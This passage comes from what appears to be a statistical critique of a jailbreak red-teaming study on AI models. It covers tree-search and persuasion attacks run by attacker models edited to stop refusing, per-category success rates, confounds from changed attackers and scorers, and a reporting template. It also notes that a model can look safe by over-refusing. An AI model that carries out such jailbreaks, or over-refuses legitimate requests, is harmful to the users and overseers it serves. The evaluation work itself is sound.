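| Persuasion | 1 of 747 (0.1%) | 34 of 747 (4.6%) | 34 (4.7 to 248) |
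| Both | 77 of 1,494 (5.2%) | 75 of 1,494 (5.0%) | 0.97 (0.71 to 1.33) |

Fable 5.1 did better against tree search and worse against persuasion, and the two changes almost cancel out. Both changes are too large to be chance, even though this comparison is exploratory. With a margin of ±2 percentage points, like the one Gringras registered, the combined rates would pass an equivalence test, and a reader could conclude that nothing had changed.

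The combined rate weights the two attacks equally, which no particular attacker would do. Someone who tried both on every request would have broken 76 or 77 of the 747 requests on Fable 5. On Fable 5.1, the total would be between 41 and 75, depending on how many requests both attacks broke. Fable 5.1 therefore did at least as well as Fable 5 against that attacker, and perhaps much better, but it did far worse against someone who used only persuasion.

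#### The highest subcategory

The highest success rate for any subcategory is 45.6%, for requests to Fable 5.1 about psychological manipulation. The subcategory has 114 requests, each tried twice, so the rate corresponds to 104 successes in 228 attempts. Because the institute picked this rate from 165 combinations of model and subcategory, it needs a strict correction.

The subcategory's result passes easily. With a Bonferroni correction for 165 cells, its interval runs from about 34% to 57%, well above Fable 5.1's overall rate of 8.2%. Even if the subcategory had only 28 requests, the size of the smallest one, and both attacks always broke the same requests, the result would be about 13 successes in 28. If the true rate were 8.2%, the chance of at least that many would be about 1 in 12 million. Multiplying by 165 gives a corrected p-value of about 0.00001.

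Other high rates are less certain. The study also highlights Fable 5.1's 31.7% on white-collar crime, which is 19 successes in 60 attempts on 30 requests. If the attempts are independent, this result remains significant after the same correction. But if the two attacks broke nearly the same requests, the result would be closer to 9 in 30, with a corrected p-value of about 0.08. Opus 4.8's 26.7% on phishing and ransomware and Fable 5's 21.7% on misinformation also come from 30 requests each. Their uncorrected 95% Wilson intervals are 17% to 39% and 13% to 34%.

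A statistically solid result can still depend on what counts as harm. The institute read a sample of Fable 5.1's responses to persuasion and found that about a fifth of the confirmed successes began with a refusal or a warning. In one, the model first said it couldn't help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". The institute counts this as a success because the response still supplied the requested content. That is reasonable, but a similar list could help a victim, and another team might set a different rule. Readers need to see the rule and some of the requests before they treat 45.6% as a measure of danger.

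### What statistics cannot repair

#### A different attacker

The institute attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with Qwen3-32B, and Fable 5.1 with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. Both attackers had been edited to stop them refusing. Every ratio in the forest plot therefore compares two pairs of target and attacker, and a larger sample would only measure the combined effect of changing both more precisely.

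The study gives three reasons to think the new attacker doesn't explain the whole gap. The two attackers are similar in size and origin. A stronger attacker should help about equally with both attacks, but the gap was much larger for persuasion. A stronger attacker also shouldn't make a model look safer, yet tree search worked less well on child safety.

The second argument is weak. Persuasion depends on a single rewrite, so the attacker's writing ability may matter more than in tree search, which can recover from a poor first attempt. The study also reports a gap of 16 times for persuasion and exactly zero for tree search among answered prompts, but its tables give 18 times and 2.3 percentage points.

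The third argument has a different problem, because the scorer also changed. In the tree search on Fable 5.1, the attacker model scored its own attempts, while all the other campaigns used a separate model. The judges review only the responses that the scorer flags. If the new scorer missed more of the successful child safety attacks, the measured rate would fall even if the target model were no safer.

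The change of scorer could therefore explain part of the apparent improvement on child safety, and the change of attacker could explain part of the apparent decline under persuasion. The institute acknowledges both changes and says that the direction of the overall difference is easier to defend than its size. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker model would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the institute has not done this. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is sounder because both faced the same attacker.

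Fable 5 has also changed since the June campaign, so the study's results for it describe an earlier configuration. Poireault (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, that the model had returned with a new classifier.

#### Reused requests

Both models received the same requests, and each request appears twice in the combined results, once for each attack. The intervals and p-values above treat all of these attempts as independent. A better analysis would pair the verdicts on each request, but that requires a file with every verdict, not just the totals.

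The totals show that no pairing could make the privacy result significant, even without a correction. Tree search succeeded six times on each model, and persuasion succeeded five times on Fable 5.1 and never on Fable 5. The p-value would be lowest if tree search broke the same six requests on both models. The models would then differ on only five attempts, all of them worse for Fable 5.1, and the exact test for paired data would give p = 0.06.

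The cybersecurity result is less certain because requests were reused across attacks. Fable 5.1's 17 failures there came from 8 successful tree searches and 9 successful persuasion attempts. If the two sets of successes involved almost the same requests, the p-value could rise from 0.007 to about 0.03, which would no longer be significant after Holm's correction. The other seven differences would remain significant even with the greatest possible overlap between the attacks. There are therefore about eight clear differences.

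#### Results among answered prompts

The study also calculates success rates after leaving out empty responses:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that received an answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

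Under tree search, Fable 5 loses most of its advantage when only answered attempts count. The institute concludes that the advantage came largely from refusing more often, and that the models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasion.

But answered prompts are an improper subgroup, because each model's behaviour determines which prompts are included. Fable 5 answered about half of the tree search attempts, and those may have been unusually hard to recognize as harmful. The other models answered many more, including some that Fable 5 blocked. The three rates therefore describe different sets of prompts, so their similarity doesn't show that the models would be equally vulnerable to the same prompts.

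Blocking may also be what the developer intended. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block some cybersecurity work that professionals also do, such as developing exploits, until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users. If a study leaves out the blocked prompts, its result doesn't reflect that protection. But some empty responses could be technical faults, which a report should count separately.

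The institute is right that a model can score well by refusing too much. A study can measure this by also sending harmless requests, as Reflection AI did with Beam, and reporting how often the model refuses them. The success rate on all harmful requests can then remain the main result.

### A one-page reporting template

The template below combines these rules. The last column fills it in for the comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

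| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence stating whether the claim is that a model can fail, how often it fails, or which model fails more | Attacks succeed more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 |
| Models | Versions, test dates, system prompts and safeguards | Fable 5 as tested by June 2026, before its new classifier |
| Requests | Source, number in each category, and what a person found when reading a sample from each | 7,826 requests, with 304 to 1,593 per category |
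| Attacks | Attacker, scorer, settings and tries per request, with any differences between targets | Tree search and persuasion; the attacker changed, and so did the tree search scorer |
| Judge | Rule for success, and error rates in each category against human labels | At least four of five judge models; no large human check |
| Plan | Date, location, main categories, predicted directions and departures | None for this comparison, so every result is exploratory |
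| Comparisons | Number run, number reported and correction | Ten categories, all reported, with Holm's correction |
| Overall result | Successes, attempts, interval and category weights | 1,282 against 426, each out of 15,652; ratio 3.0 (2.7 to 3.4), weighted by number of requests |
| Categories | A forest plot with every category, and an interaction test | Eight higher for Fable 5.1, two unresolved; p < 0.001 for interaction |
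| Separate attacks | Each attack's rate, and the share of requests that at least one attack broke | On child safety, fewer successes under tree search and more under persuasion |
| Missing results | Tests dropped, blocked or unfinished, and categories the judge can't assess | No PAIR or fixed disguises for Fable 5.1 |
| Surprises | Results found by searching, labelled as exploratory, with a plan to retest them | Manipulation: 104 of 228 attempts on Fable 5.1; retest with new requests |
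| Abstract | The overall result, its main weakness, and planned category results only | "Attacks succeeded three times as often on Fable 5.1, but the attacker model also changed" |
| Data | One line per verdict, with identifiers for the request, category, model, attack and judge | Would allow a paired analysis of the 7,826 requests |
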